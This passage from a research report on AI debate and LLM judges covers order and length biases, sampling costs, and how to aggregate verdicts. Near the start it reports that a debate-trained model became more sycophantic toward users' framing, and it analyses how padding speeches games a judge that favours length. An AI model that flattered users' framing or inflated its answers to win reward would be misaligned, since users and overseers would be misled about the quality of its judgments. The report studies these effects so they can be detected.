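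The model had learned to write more decisively. It used "must" and "should" much more often, and words like "because" and "though" less often. Of the style features the researchers measured, these words of obligation were most strongly linked to the judge's reward. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to start from the most readily available premise, which is often the one in the user's question. The examples in the prompt made the model even more consistent and far more accepting of framing, which fits this account.

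The gain in consistency was also specific to the task. When the trained model judged the human-written arguments again, it reversed its verdict on 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. It was as accurate as before on the pairs that both versions resolved. A developer who tested only the dilemmas would have missed that the judge supplying the reward was becoming more sensitive to order on the human-written arguments.

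Two further runs each changed one part of the method. The main run trained the model only on its visible answers, using dilemmas from novels. One variation also trained the model's private reasoning, and the other used artificial dilemmas instead. Both models kept nearly all of the gain in consistency but were more sycophantic than the main one, by 3.7 and 4.6 percentage points. Training the private reasoning recovered about two points of accuracy on the fables, but the model accepted users' framing even more often.

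No run judged pairs in only one order, so the experiment can't show that scoring reversals as ties made the model more consistent. A general habit of giving firm answers could have had the same effect. The researchers also trained only one size of model, once per configuration, and never against a separate, fixed judge. They tested the judge only on human-written arguments, and no person rated the model's arguments. The experiment is good evidence that consistency can improve without better moral judgment, but weak evidence about how two-order scoring affects debaters who answer each other.

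### Biases that reordering leaves in place

The DeepMind judge also favored longer answers, even though it compared every pair in both orders. Before any correction, an answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its group received an advantage about 0.30 standard deviations higher.

Swapping two speeches doesn't change their lengths, so any bonus for length is the same in both orders. If Ban gains c in log-odds by writing more than Keep, averaging the log-odds gives q + c, where q is the judge's real preference. Dropping the reversals gives 2(q + c), which doubles the length bonus along with the preference.

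Suppose the two sides' arguments are equally good, the position effect b is 1, and padding earns Ban a bonus of c = 0.5. Without padding, Ban's averaged verdict and its win rate among stable verdicts are both 0.50. Padding raises them to 0.60 and 0.73. If reversals are worth zero to both sides, padding raises Ban's reward from 0.20 to 0.31. Ban gains by padding under every rule, and its gain over an unpadded speech is largest when the arguments are most evenly matched. If Keep learns to pad as well, the two bonuses cancel out and the win rates return to their original values, so the speeches would be longer but the reward curves would show nothing unusual.

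Mikhailov and colleagues found that, across both orders, their twelve model judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people judging the same pairs. On overall quality, the models and people differed by 0.2 points when the responses were similar in length, but the models favoured the longer one by 9.1 points more than people did when it was at least twice as long. Longer responses also had different content, so the gap isn't purely an effect of length.

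The people who judged the detective debates showed the same pattern with other devices. Liu and colleagues found that the side with the manipulated speeches won 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second, so balancing the order would still leave that side ahead. Padding had the largest estimated effect of the four devices, 11.1 points, but the sample was too small to establish an effect for any single device.

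The developers can detect a preference for length only by varying the length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes two such tests. The first compares an answer with a longer version that adds nothing useful, and the second compares a complete answer with a truncated one. A judge that selects only on length will choose the longer text both times, while one that selects on content will choose it only in the second test. Three of the judges clearly favoured the padded version and a Claude model slightly favoured the original, so the developers would need to test their own judge.

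The judge's preference for longer arguments is harder to correct than to find. The DeepMind team penalised each argument for being longer than its group's average, which almost exactly cancelled the preference within each group. But the model's answers still grew from 780 to 1,078 words, because the penalty doesn't increase when all eight arguments get longer together. The team attributes the growth mainly to the new style and to training only the visible answer, and doesn't think the model was exploiting the judge. A fixed word limit, like the one in Kenton and colleagues' run, would have stopped the growth whatever the cause.

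## Cost, noise and human judges who can hear a debate only once

A word limit takes almost no work to enforce. Removing the effect of order takes more, because developers need extra judgments on each question and sometimes extra debates. How many they need depends on the target and on how noisy the judge is. Human judges add another difficulty because they remember the first hearing.

### What a second order costs

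Suppose a debate costs D to produce and a verdict on it costs J. One debate with one verdict costs D + J. Judging the same speeches again in the other order brings the total to D + 2J. Re-running the debate with the other side opening, and judging that instead, brings it to 2D + 2J.

With AI judges, D is often much larger than J. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about short stories that the judge had not read. In their main comparison, each debater drafted 16 versions of every argument, and another model scored how persuasive each draft was. A three-round debate between two debaters therefore took 96 drafts and 96 scores. Asking the judge for a second verdict adds one call to that total, while re-running the debate doubles it.

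When the judges are human, the verdicts are the expensive part. In the detective debates, Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50 for a session of about 15 minutes, which produced one verdict.

Developers who already sample several votes may not have to pay more. They can collect four votes on the car ban with Ban first and four with Keep first, instead of all eight with Ban first.

The number of judgments needed to cover every order rises much faster when a judge reads several separate arguments at once, because n arguments have n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders. Three arguments have 6 orders, five have 120 and eight have 40,320. Google DeepMind's experiment on moral arguments avoided this by comparing its eight arguments in pairs, which took 56 judgments. The developers could also show the judge all eight in a few random orders and average the scores. *Trustworthy Method Comparison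 with AI Judges* (2026) models an AI judge scoring a shuffled batch, where each rating depends partly on the ratings before it and partly on a shift that affects the whole batch. In this model, however, averaging over shuffles can produce an answer that differs from the judge's own, and a larger budget can make the developers more confident in the averaged answer.

### One random order or both orders

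The developers don't need both orders to estimate the averaged verdict m. Since m is Ban's chance of winning when a coin flip sets the order, a single vote in a random order is an unbiased estimate of it. That estimate is very noisy, because a vote can only be 1 or 0.

A second vote reduces the noise, and reduces it more if the judge reads the other order. The usual measure of noise is the variance, the average squared distance from m. If a coin decides the order separately for each vote, and the votes are otherwise independent, the mean of two votes has variance

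m(1 − m) / 2

With exactly one vote in each order, the variance is

[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / 4

Let g be the order gap, so that p₁ = m + g/2 and p₂ = m − g/2. Substituting these into the last expression gives

m(1 − m) / 2 − g²/8

Two coin tosses give the same order half the time, and the mean then reflects only that order. Balancing the orders prevents this and so lowers the variance by g²/8.

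| Ban's win rate when first | When second | Order gap | Variance, two random orders | Variance, one vote per order | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.115 | 4% |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.123 | 0.105 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.124 | 0.044 | 65% |

The middle row is the car ban. With a gap of 0.20, the developers would hardly notice the difference. With a gap of 0.80, they would need almost six votes in random orders to match the precision of two balanced votes. When m is near one half, the proportional reduction is roughly g², so it stays small until the gap is large.

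Drawing the order once and using it for every vote is much worse. For eight votes on the car ban, the variance is 0.026 with four votes in each order, 0.031 with a separate coin toss for each vote, and 0.062 if one toss sets the order for all eight. More than half of that last figure, g²/4 = 0.035, comes from the toss itself, and taking more votes doesn't reduce it.

### Why the 2024 advice conflicted

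Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges were biased towards particular positions in the order, and advised judging every debate in both orders. Later that year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which tested debate on nine tasks with known answers, including mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. Using both orders made no significant difference to the judges' average accuracy and slightly reduced its variance, so they concluded that randomising the order was enough.

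The two teams used different single-order baselines. According to a footnote by Kenton and colleagues, Khan's team always put the correct answer first when it used only one order. In that setup, a judge that is right 70% of the time when the correct answer comes first and 50% when it comes second would score 70%, although its average over both orders is 60%. Adding the other order corrects this error. Kenton's team had already randomised which answer came first, so its single-order figure was unbiased.

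The average would stay the same whatever the size of the gap, so it is no evidence that order had little effect on the judges. The team found that judges often had a position bias, and that it was stronger in debate than in the other formats tested. Khan's team presented the same debates again in reversed order, but this team held new ones, so its comparison also includes changes in the speeches.

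Both pieces of advice can be right for different judges, and later tests support this. Xu and colleagues compared ten balanced orders of score descriptions with ten random ones and found no detectable difference in agreement with human ratings in 10 of 12 tests, as the formula would predict for modest position effects. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports that language-model judges from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places.

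Other judges are much less steady. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts from a small Qwen model and 12% to 15% from larger MiniMax models. Legal disputes are closer to value questions, since each party argues its case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Chance accounts for some of these changes, but almost every judge changed its verdict considerably more often when the order was reversed than when it read no arguments.

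None of these tests used debates about value questions. It would be sensible for developers to measure the gap on a sample of their own questions and collect extra votes to balance the order only if the gap is large. If they are already collecting two or more votes, they may as well balance the order, since this requires no extra votes.

### Why one order cannot reveal a stable verdict

Randomising the order of the debate works only for the averaged verdict. A stable verdict depends on how the judge would vote in both orders, and we can't tell from a vote in one order how the same judge would have voted in the other.

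Suppose a judge decides 1,000 questions, each in one random order, and Ban's side wins half the time whether it comes first or second. The judge might favour Ban's side on half of the questions and Keep's on the other half regardless of order, so every verdict would be stable. Or the judge might always pick the first speaker on half of the questions and the last speaker on the rest, so no verdict would be stable. The votes would look the same in both cases, but coverage would be 100% in the first and zero in the second.

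Any rule that gives both sides zero for a reversal, or drops it, needs at least two judgments per question. With only one, whatever reward the developers attach to each combination of order and vote, its expected value is a constant plus a multiple of p₁ plus a multiple of p₂. Ban's chance of winning in both orders is p₁ × p₂ if the votes are independent, and no such sum can equal that product for every judge.

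Developers who require agreement across many presentations can collect fewer votes by stopping at the first disagreement. If a judge favours Ban 70% of the time under each of six presentations, this takes 3.4 votes on average instead of 6.

### Where to spend the next judgment

A second order is only one of the things that extra money can buy. The alternatives reduce different kinds of error:

| Extra spending | Chance in the votes | Effect of order | Luck in how the speeches turned out | Luck in which questions were chosen |
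|---|---|---|---|---|
| More votes in the same order | Reduces | No change | No change | No change |
| Votes in the other order | Reduces | Balances | No change | No change |
| New debates on the same question | Reduces | Balances if the order varies | Reduces | No change |
| New questions | Reduces | Balances on average if the order varies | Reduces | Reduces |

For training debaters across many topics, adding new questions usually helps more than adding votes per question. Suppose Ban's side wins half the time overall, but its win rate varies between questions with a variance of 0.04, a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With 64 judgments, one vote on each of 64 questions estimates the overall win rate with a variance of 0.0039. Eight votes on each of eight questions give a variance of 0.0083, more than twice as high.

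However, 64 questions also need 64 debates. If producing a debate costs as much as c verdicts, the standard formula for sampling in two stages gives the best number of votes per debate as

√(c × 0.21 / 0.04)

Here 0.21 is the average variance of a single vote on a given question. If a debate costs the same as one verdict, the answer is about two votes, and the developers can collect one in each order. If a debate costs ten times as much, the answer is about seven. These figures are invented, but the developers could estimate their own from a pilot run.

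Debates about school uniforms don't help settle the verdict on the car ban itself, so the developers have to collect more votes or run more debates about cars. Extra votes from one AI judge may add less information than independent votes would. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority voting added little accuracy because the judges' errors were not independent. If the correlation between votes is 0.3, nine votes carry as much information as about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more votes can't raise that figure above about 3.3.

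Pooling verdicts from different people seems to work better. When Khan and colleagues combined the verdicts of up to six human judges per question, accuracy rose from 88% to as much as 98%. They could not tell whether the gain came from cancelling the judges' mistakes or from compensating for debates in which the honest side had argued badly. A value question would add another complication, because people may disagree about the car ban without anyone being mistaken.

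### How repeatable AI judges are

Repeated votes matter more if the judge often contradicts itself. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the votes on a pair went against the majority, and on 28% of pairs more than 20% did. It took 11 votes, on average, for their majority to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability. The answers were deliberately close in quality. Their order was random each time, so these figures combine ordinary chance with order effects.

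Commercial models are not fully repeatable even when developers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times at temperature zero and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 5% overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed. This noise hardly affected its overall ranking of ten models. Most of the remaining uncertainty in the ranking came from the benchmark's limited sample of questions, which further supports adding new questions when the aim is an overall average.

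Verdicts on individual questions can still be noisy after averaging over both orders. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results. A rerun at temperature zero moved the overall score by about one point on a 100-point scale but changed the outcome (a win for either side or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. Changes in favor of one model nearly cancelled out those in favor of the other. The outcome changed on 43.4% of prompts that had been exact ties, but on only about 5% of those with the clearest margins.

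For the car ban, a debater's average reward over a long training run could therefore be quite reliable even though the winner of any one debate is not. A model trained to predict the winner of each debate would learn from those unreliable labels. The averaged probability is a better label because it at least shows that the verdict was close.

A more repeatable judge can also be less decisive. When Yorke asked for a verdict with no reasoning, reruns changed only 2% to 7% of outcomes. But in the simplest version of that setup, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The instructions had changed in other ways too, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

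To separate order effects from this kind of noise, Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the rate at which plain repetition changed the verdict. They repeated only the original order, which can hide an order effect. If a judge picks Ban 50% of the time in the original order and 90% in the other, a vote in the original order disagrees with a second vote half the time, whichever order the second vote uses, so the subtraction gives zero. Repeating both orders avoids this problem. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can understate bias for inconsistent judges, though most of theirs were consistent.

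The same team tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. All eight changed verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. But they cost 37 times less than the 2026 language-model judges, so running them on both orders would still be about 18 times cheaper than running a language-model judge on one.

### How the software reads the verdict

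Many ordinary language models can report how likely they were to choose each verdict, so a probability could replace repeated votes from them as well. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of a judge's probability distribution with its single most likely verdict, and found that the mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 tests. When judges compared two answers, the researchers presented them in both orders and averaged the results.

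The probabilities are less informative if the judge reasons first. When GPT-4o chose between two answers on one benchmark, the average spread of its probabilities (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. After writing out an argument for Ban, the model is nearly certain of Ban, but it might reach a different answer if it reasoned again, so the developers would still need several samples.

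Skipping the judge's reasoning can distort the measured effect of order. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studies software that takes the verdict from a model's first token, the first word or piece of a word in its answer. Some judges would otherwise have begun with an explanation. The software still compares only the probabilities of the two permitted labels and reports the more probable one, even if the model was unlikely to write either.

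The team found 924 pairs of answers on which a judge would not have started with a verdict in both orders. When the verdict was read from the first token, it reversed with the order on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its answer out in full. Nearly all of the first-token reversals came from choosing whichever answer appeared first. All of the pairs came from three small Qwen models, so the distortion may differ in size for other or stronger judges.

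Accuracy was nearly the same whether the software read the verdict from the judge's first token or let the judge keep writing when it had not started with a verdict. The difference was less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, partly because the judges were close to guessing on these pairs. The choice of method matters much more for the training targets. For one Qwen judge on a set of difficult questions, the reversal rate was 73.1% with the first method and 51.1% with the second. Coverage would therefore rise from 27% to 49% without any change to the judge or the answers. Developers who count only stable verdicts should check how their software reads verdicts before they conclude that a question has no stable one.

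### People who have already heard the debate

An AI judge can read the car ban debate in one order and then start afresh with the other, but a person would remember the first reading. Khan and colleagues reused questions freely with AI judges, but never gave human judges the same question twice, or even two questions about the same story. This left them with only 200 usable questions for all of their human experiments.

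The developers could bring the same people back a month later to hear the debate in the other order. But someone who gives the same verdict again may just remember it, and someone who changes it may have thought of a new objection in the meantime. Using separate groups, with each person hearing the debate once in a randomly assigned order, would measure the averaged verdict and the order gap without memory effects. However, measuring the gap on one question to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 190 people per group. At the rate paid in the detective experiment, that would cost about $1,700, and it would require nearly as many people as that experiment used for all 68 of its debates.

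Separate groups also leave the number of reversals largely unknown. Suppose 70% of people choose Ban when it comes first and 50% choose it when it comes second. The share who would choose Ban in both orders can be no more than 50%, and it must be at least 20% because the two percentages add up to 120%. The table shows the two extremes, both of which fit the results.

| How people would vote if they could hear both orders afresh | Fewest reversals | Most reversals |
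|---|---|---|
| Ban both times | 50% | 20% |
| Keep both times | 30% | 0% |
| The first speaker both times | 20% | 50% |
| The last speaker both times | 0% | 30% |
| Total who reverse | 20% | 80% |

Even if the two groups showed no gap, the speaking order could still affect individual judges. If Ban won 60% of the votes in both groups, up to 80% of the judges could be people who would reverse their vote if the order were swapped, as long as equal numbers favoured the first speaker and the last.

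### Narrowing the range

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what economists can learn when each person makes only one choice. They use "frame" for any feature of presentation that should not affect preferences, including order. Their main assumption is that a frame never turns anyone away from the option it favors. In this example, some people may choose Ban only when it comes first, but nobody chooses it only when it comes second.

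Under that assumption, anyone who votes for Ban when it comes second would also have voted for it when it came first. The 50% who do so are therefore the people who would choose Ban in both orders. Similarly, the 30% who vote for Keep when Ban comes first would choose Keep in both. Together they make up 80% of the judges, and Ban's share of these consistent judges is

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.30) = 62.5%

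Twenty percent of the judges always follow the first speaker, so averaging over both speaking orders counts them as evenly split. The averaged verdict is therefore 60%, slightly closer to one half than the verdict of the remaining judges.

The 2018 working-paper version by Goldin and Reck sets out three further assumptions. Order must not change which side a person really prefers. The groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. People who would choose the same side in both orders must actually prefer that side. This last assumption fails if Ban wins people over by padding its speeches, because the padding works in either order.

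The assumption that nobody moves against the frame is also doubtful for debates. The opening case may win some people over, while others mostly remember what they heard last. Suppose 30% of judges always favour the first speaker and 10% always favour the last. The results will be the same 70% and 50% if another 40% choose Ban both times and 20% choose Keep both times. Ban's true share of the consistent judges is then 40 out of 60, or 66.7%, but the formula still gives 62.5%. This is because it adds the 10% who favour the last speaker to the consistent judges on both sides, which pulls the result towards one half. Without the assumption, the developers can conclude only that Ban's share is between 62.5% and 100%.

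AI judges differ in which position they favor. In the experiment with score descriptions, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first of five options too often and Gemma-3-27B chose the last too often. A panel that mixed such models would violate the assumption, although the developers could show both orders to each model. With human judges, the developers would have to rely on the wider range or find evidence about individual judges.

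The formula also leaves out judges whose choice would change with the frame. If nobody moves against the frame, the share of all judges who really prefer Ban lies between 50% and 70%. If some do, that share could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Goldin and Reck point out that most people may prefer one option even though a majority chooses the other under every frame.

They suggest learning about these people by changing how strongly the frame affects them. For example, the developers could give some judges more time. Suppose Ban's support among these judges is 66% when it comes first and 56% when it comes second. The consistent share rises from 80% to 90%, and the share choosing Ban in both orders rises from 50% to 56%, so 60% of the newly consistent judges favour Ban. This works only if extra time makes judges less sensitive to order without changing what they prefer. In a debate, extra time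 might also help them understand Keep's objections, which could change the minds of judges who were already consistent.

A more direct check is to have each person judge many different debates, with the order drawn at random each time. Nobody hears the same debate twice, but a tendency to favour the last speaker will show up over many verdicts. Khan's 21 human judges gave about 45 verdicts each in the final test, enough to detect someone who picks the first speaker 70% of the time. Measuring a person's leaning to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 debates, or 25 hours at 15 minutes each. If some people leaned towards the first speaker and others towards the last, the developers would know not to trust the 62.5%. If everyone leaned the same way, the figure would be more credible but still uncertain, because a person who usually favours the first speaker might favour the last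 one on the car ban.

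## Whether an order-free verdict is one the judge would endorse on reflection

The judge might not accept Ban's averaged verdict of 0.5625 as what they think about cars in the city centre, even if the developers collected enough verdicts to measure it with almost no sampling error. Whether the judge would accept it depends on what it means to endorse a verdict on reflection, and there are at least three accounts of that.

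### Three meanings of endorsement

The best-known account comes from the philosopher John Rawls. *Reflective Equilibrium*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a person begins with considered judgments, those they make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for general principles that explain these judgments and extend them to new cases. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person can revise either one. They reach equilibrium when their principles and judgments agree, after considering a wide range of rival principles and the arguments for them. An earlier entry in the same encyclopedia describes the result as a set of views that people are "un-inclined to revise any further".

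Suppose the judge of the car ban believes that the city should put children's safety ahead of drivers' convenience and that nobody should lose their only way of getting to a doctor. The principle "always choose the policy with the fewest road injuries" fits the first belief but may conflict with the second. The judge could add an exception to the principle or decide that the second belief was too strong. On this account, the judge endorses a verdict for Ban on reflection if they would still hold it after many rounds of such adjustment. Nobody can complete the process, because it would mean considering every plausible principle and argument.

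Another account replaces the process with an imaginary adviser. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, describes the view that a person's good is whatever their fully informed self would have them pursue. In debate, this would mean that the judge endorses a verdict if their fully informed self would want them to give it. Rosati objects that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and an adviser who knows everything may have very different concerns. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, raises a similar worry. A being with full information would need a mind far larger than any human's. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which prefers intricate patterns of light to a field of happy puppies and can't explain why. It is unclear why the original person should defer to it.

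Endorsement can also mean that the judge agrees the developers' procedure for reaching the verdict was fair, perhaps before knowing who won. Rawls's method allows this, because people may be more confident about the conditions for choosing principles than about any particular principle. In his original position, people choose the rules of their society without knowing what their place in it will be. Tossing a coin to decide who speaks first is a much more modest procedure of the same kind.

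These accounts can disagree about the same verdict. A judge might approve of the coin toss and still think that Ban should have lost.

### Why the judge might want order removed

Judges would explain a vote for Ban by talking about air quality or children walking to school, and few would say "I heard it first". If the order changed their vote anyway, they fell short of a standard they already hold, so the developers don't have to impose one. Some critics of reflective equilibrium similarly argue that moral judgments are unreliable if they vary with factors that the people making them consider irrelevant. *Do large language models rank moral values?* applies this standard to AI models, and treats it as a fault if the order of the options changes a model's moral conclusion.

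Rawls allows considered judgments at any level of generality, so one of the judge's can be that the order of the speeches shouldn't matter. The judge is probably more confident of this than of any verdict on the car ban, so when the two conflict, it makes sense to revise the verdict.

Carlsmith asks why attitudes about how to decide should take priority over attitudes to the thing being decided. Suppose someone wants a colleague to fail, but wishes they didn't want this. It isn't obvious why the second desire should take priority over the first. This is less of a problem for the effect of speaking order, because the judge has no desire for the first speaker to win and so gives up nothing they value when the effect is removed.

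The judge's standard requires only that the verdict be the same in both orders. Giving Ban the average probability, 0.5625, in both orders would satisfy it, but so would giving 0.75 or 0.375 in both. On reflection, the judge might decide that they understood the question better in one order and stand by that verdict. They could therefore want an order-free verdict without wanting the average.

### Stable prejudice

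An order-invariant verdict is not always one the judge would endorse on reflection. Suppose the judge thinks that people who drive into the city centre are lazy. The judge will vote for Ban in both orders, and probably under every wording, so the verdict would pass a test of order. But if Keep pointed out that many of these drivers can't walk far, the judge might be embarrassed and withdraw the verdict.

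Endorsement doesn't guarantee a good verdict either. Critics of Rawls's method say that a set of beliefs can be coherent and still be fiction. Someone who began with an unshakeable belief in killing people at random could still hold it in reflective equilibrium. Defenders compare this person to a scientist who seems to follow scientific procedure but whose commitment to creationism spoils the results. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it won't reassure developers who have to train on such a person's verdicts.

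*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies. If a judge is biased but willing to adjust when someone reveals the bias, a debater can win by revealing it, and the debates could end up unbiased. If a judge welcomes statements that reinforce the bias, debaters will supply more of them. Either judge might not have an order gap. To tell them apart, the developers could have Keep name the suspected bias in one version of its speech and see whether the verdict changes.

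Counting only stable verdicts could make prejudice more influential, because a firm prejudice can make a verdict stable. Rawls suggested a similar filter, which leaves out judgments that people make with hesitation. The philosopher Joseph Raz replied that low confidence makes a judgment likely to be overridden during reflection, but is no reason to exclude it beforehand. The Stanford entry gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who is also faintly attracted to equality and liberty. Without the hesitant judgments, this person would have only the far-right ones to reflect on, and nothing to correct them with.

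The judge who despises drivers may be in the same position. Suppose they also feel some sympathy for the plumber with a van, but it affects their vote only when they have just read about the plumber. On questions where this sympathy matters, their verdict will change with the order, so training will exclude it. The remaining verdicts will reflect the contempt without the sympathy.

### A view the judge holds in no order

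Averaging keeps the hesitant verdicts, but it can combine them into a position that the judge never takes. Suppose the judge supports the car ban only if two claims are both true:

P: quieter streets are worth the trouble that a ban would cause drivers.

Q: the city can make fair exemptions for people who can't manage without a car.

Suppose the judge reads three of the eight possible transcripts of a three-round debate afresh and answers as follows:

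| Transcript | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second order | Yes | No | No |
| Third order | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The judge is consistent every time, but the majority verdicts accept P, accept Q and reject "P and Q", which is a contradiction. Reading all eight transcripts doesn't necessarily prevent this. If three transcripts lead the judge to accept both claims, two to accept only P, two to accept only Q and one to reject both, then the majority accepts P and Q each separately by five to three but rejects "P and Q" by the same margin.

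List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that this problem is not limited to majority voting. Their theorem is about combining several people's views, but it applies equally well to combining one judge's verdicts from several orders. The combining rule must work for any verdicts that are consistent within each order, give no order special weight, and decide every claim in the same way, using only the separate verdicts on that claim. No rule that meets these three conditions can always produce a set of verdicts that is complete, is consistent, and includes everything that follows from it.

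The theorem covers yes-or-no verdicts, and List and Pettit set degrees of confidence aside, so it does not apply to averaged probabilities. In the table, the averages are two-thirds for P, two-thirds for Q and one-third for "P and Q", which are consistent with each other. The contradiction appears only when the developers turn each average into a winner. A model trained to predict the averages would therefore be coherent, whereas one trained to predict who wins each question might not be.

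Unlike averaged probabilities, averaged log-odds don't always convert back to probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose a judge chooses among Ban, Keep and Toll, the debater who wants to charge cars for entry. In one order the judge gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and in another 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. The averaged probabilities are 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05, which add up to 1. If the developers average each option's log-odds and convert back, they get 0.41, 0.41 and 0.05, which add up to only 0.87. They could rescale these numbers to add up to 1, but the results would no longer match the averaged log-odds.

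Averaging a judge's verdicts over different orders can produce an opinion the judge never held, even if the average is coherent. Suppose the judge gives P and Q a probability of 0.9 each in one order and 0.1 each in another, and always treats them as independent. The probability that both are true is then 0.81 in the first order and 0.01 in the second, which averages to 0.41. But P and Q each average 0.5, so if they were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25. A model trained to match these averages would treat evidence for P as strong evidence for Q, although the judge doesn't do so in either order.

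*Do large language models rank moral values?* provides a real example. It tested five models on violations of different moral principles, at six levels of severity and in both orders, which made 12 sets of choices per model. Reversing the order changed the ranking of the principles, or the way in which the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. But averaging all 12 sets gave four of the five models clear and very similar rankings, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any single set. Order wasn't the only cause of this mismatch, because the averages also covered different levels of severity. The study also took each choice from the first token, without letting the models reason. Still, anyone who saw only the averages would have thought these models had a settled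 moral outlook, which their individual choices didn't show.

### Ways around the contradiction

List and Pettit describe several ways for a group to escape the theorem by giving something up, and most have a counterpart in debate.

The least demanding solution works when the orders can be lined up so that, for every claim, all the yes verdicts are at one end and all the no verdicts at the other. Suppose the judge accepts P and Q in the transcript most favourable to Ban, only P in a middling one, and neither in the least favourable. The majority accepts P, rejects Q and rejects the ban, which matches the judge's view in the middle transcript. With any odd number of transcripts that line up this way, the majority view is one the judge holds in some order. The three orders in the table can't be lined up this way. The developers could check for this before treating a majority verdict as the judge's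 view.

Another option is to use the verdict from one order. This also guarantees a view the judge has actually held, but it brings back the problem the developers were trying to solve, unless they have good reason to think the judge understood the debate best in that order.

The developers could also take verdicts only on P and Q and work out the verdict on the ban from those. In the table, Ban would then win, whereas Keep would win if they asked only about the ban. List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about which claims are the premises and which is the conclusion, so the choice of which claims to ask about could decide the debate.

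Taking a majority vote on each premise can even overrule a unanimous verdict. In one of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety guard. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has the support of two employees, so voting on the conditions would approve it. Similarly, a judge who heard a debate in three orders could reject a proposal each time, while a training target based on the majority judgment on each premise accepted it. It is hard to see how the judge could endorse that result, even if each step was fair.

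Finally, a group can leave some questions unanswered. If it accepts only what every member accepts, its views will be consistent as long as each member's are. Stable verdicts follow this rule, but the cycle among Ban, Keep and Toll can still occur because the judge's separate verdicts were already inconsistent.

The developers can avoid contradictions without requiring unanimity. With k linked claims, it is enough to accept a claim only when more than (k − 1)/k of the verdicts support it. For P, Q and "P and Q", this means more than two-thirds, or at least six of the eight transcripts. The developers could then answer more questions than if they required all eight. But P and Q could each win in six transcripts while "P and Q" wins in only four. The developers would then have to either leave the ban undecided, although it follows from two claims they have accepted, or accept it with only half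 the verdicts in its favor.

### When the order is part of the argument

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that it can be too hasty to count any effect of order as a fault in the judge, as this report has done so far. They distinguish updating effects from genuine ordering effects. In an updating effect, people give their opinions as they go, and an earlier example changes what they think of a later one. They may have learned something from the earlier example, so the effect alone is no reason to distrust them. In a genuine ordering effect, people have seen everything before they answer, but their answers still depend on the order, which Horne and Livengood regard as more suspicious. They also warn that if every kind of sensitivity to order made a judgment unreliable, we would have to distrust perception, memory,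 testimony and careful reasoning too.

A debate judge normally votes after reading both sides, so the order gap in the car ban is the more suspicious kind. But an earlier speech can still affect how well the judge understands a later one. Suppose Ban explains that "private cars" doesn't include tradespeople's vans, and Keep's speech is mostly about the plumber. A judge who reads Ban first can see that the plumber would be exempt, while one who reads Keep first pictures the plumber stranded outside the city centre and may not correct this after reading Ban's definition. The verdict with Ban first is better informed, and averaging the two verdicts gives weight to one based on a misunderstanding.

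The developers could test this explanation by letting some judges reread both speeches before they vote. If the misunderstanding caused the gap, the verdicts with Keep first should move towards those with Ban first. If the gap stays the same, the judges probably weren't just missing a definition.

Even a formal rule for updating beliefs can depend on order. Horne and Livengood discuss Jeffrey conditionalisation, which applies when evidence makes a claim e more or less likely without making it certain. The new probability of another claim p is

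new(p) = old(p given e) × new(e) + old(p given not e) × new(not e)

Suppose the judge wonders whether a ban would reduce traffic or just move it to the ring road, and whether the city's traffic model is reliable. They start at 50% on both questions. They think a ban has an 80% chance of reducing traffic if the model is reliable, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Ban's speech then moves them up to 80% on whether traffic would fall, and Keep's speech moves them down to 30% on whether the model is reliable.

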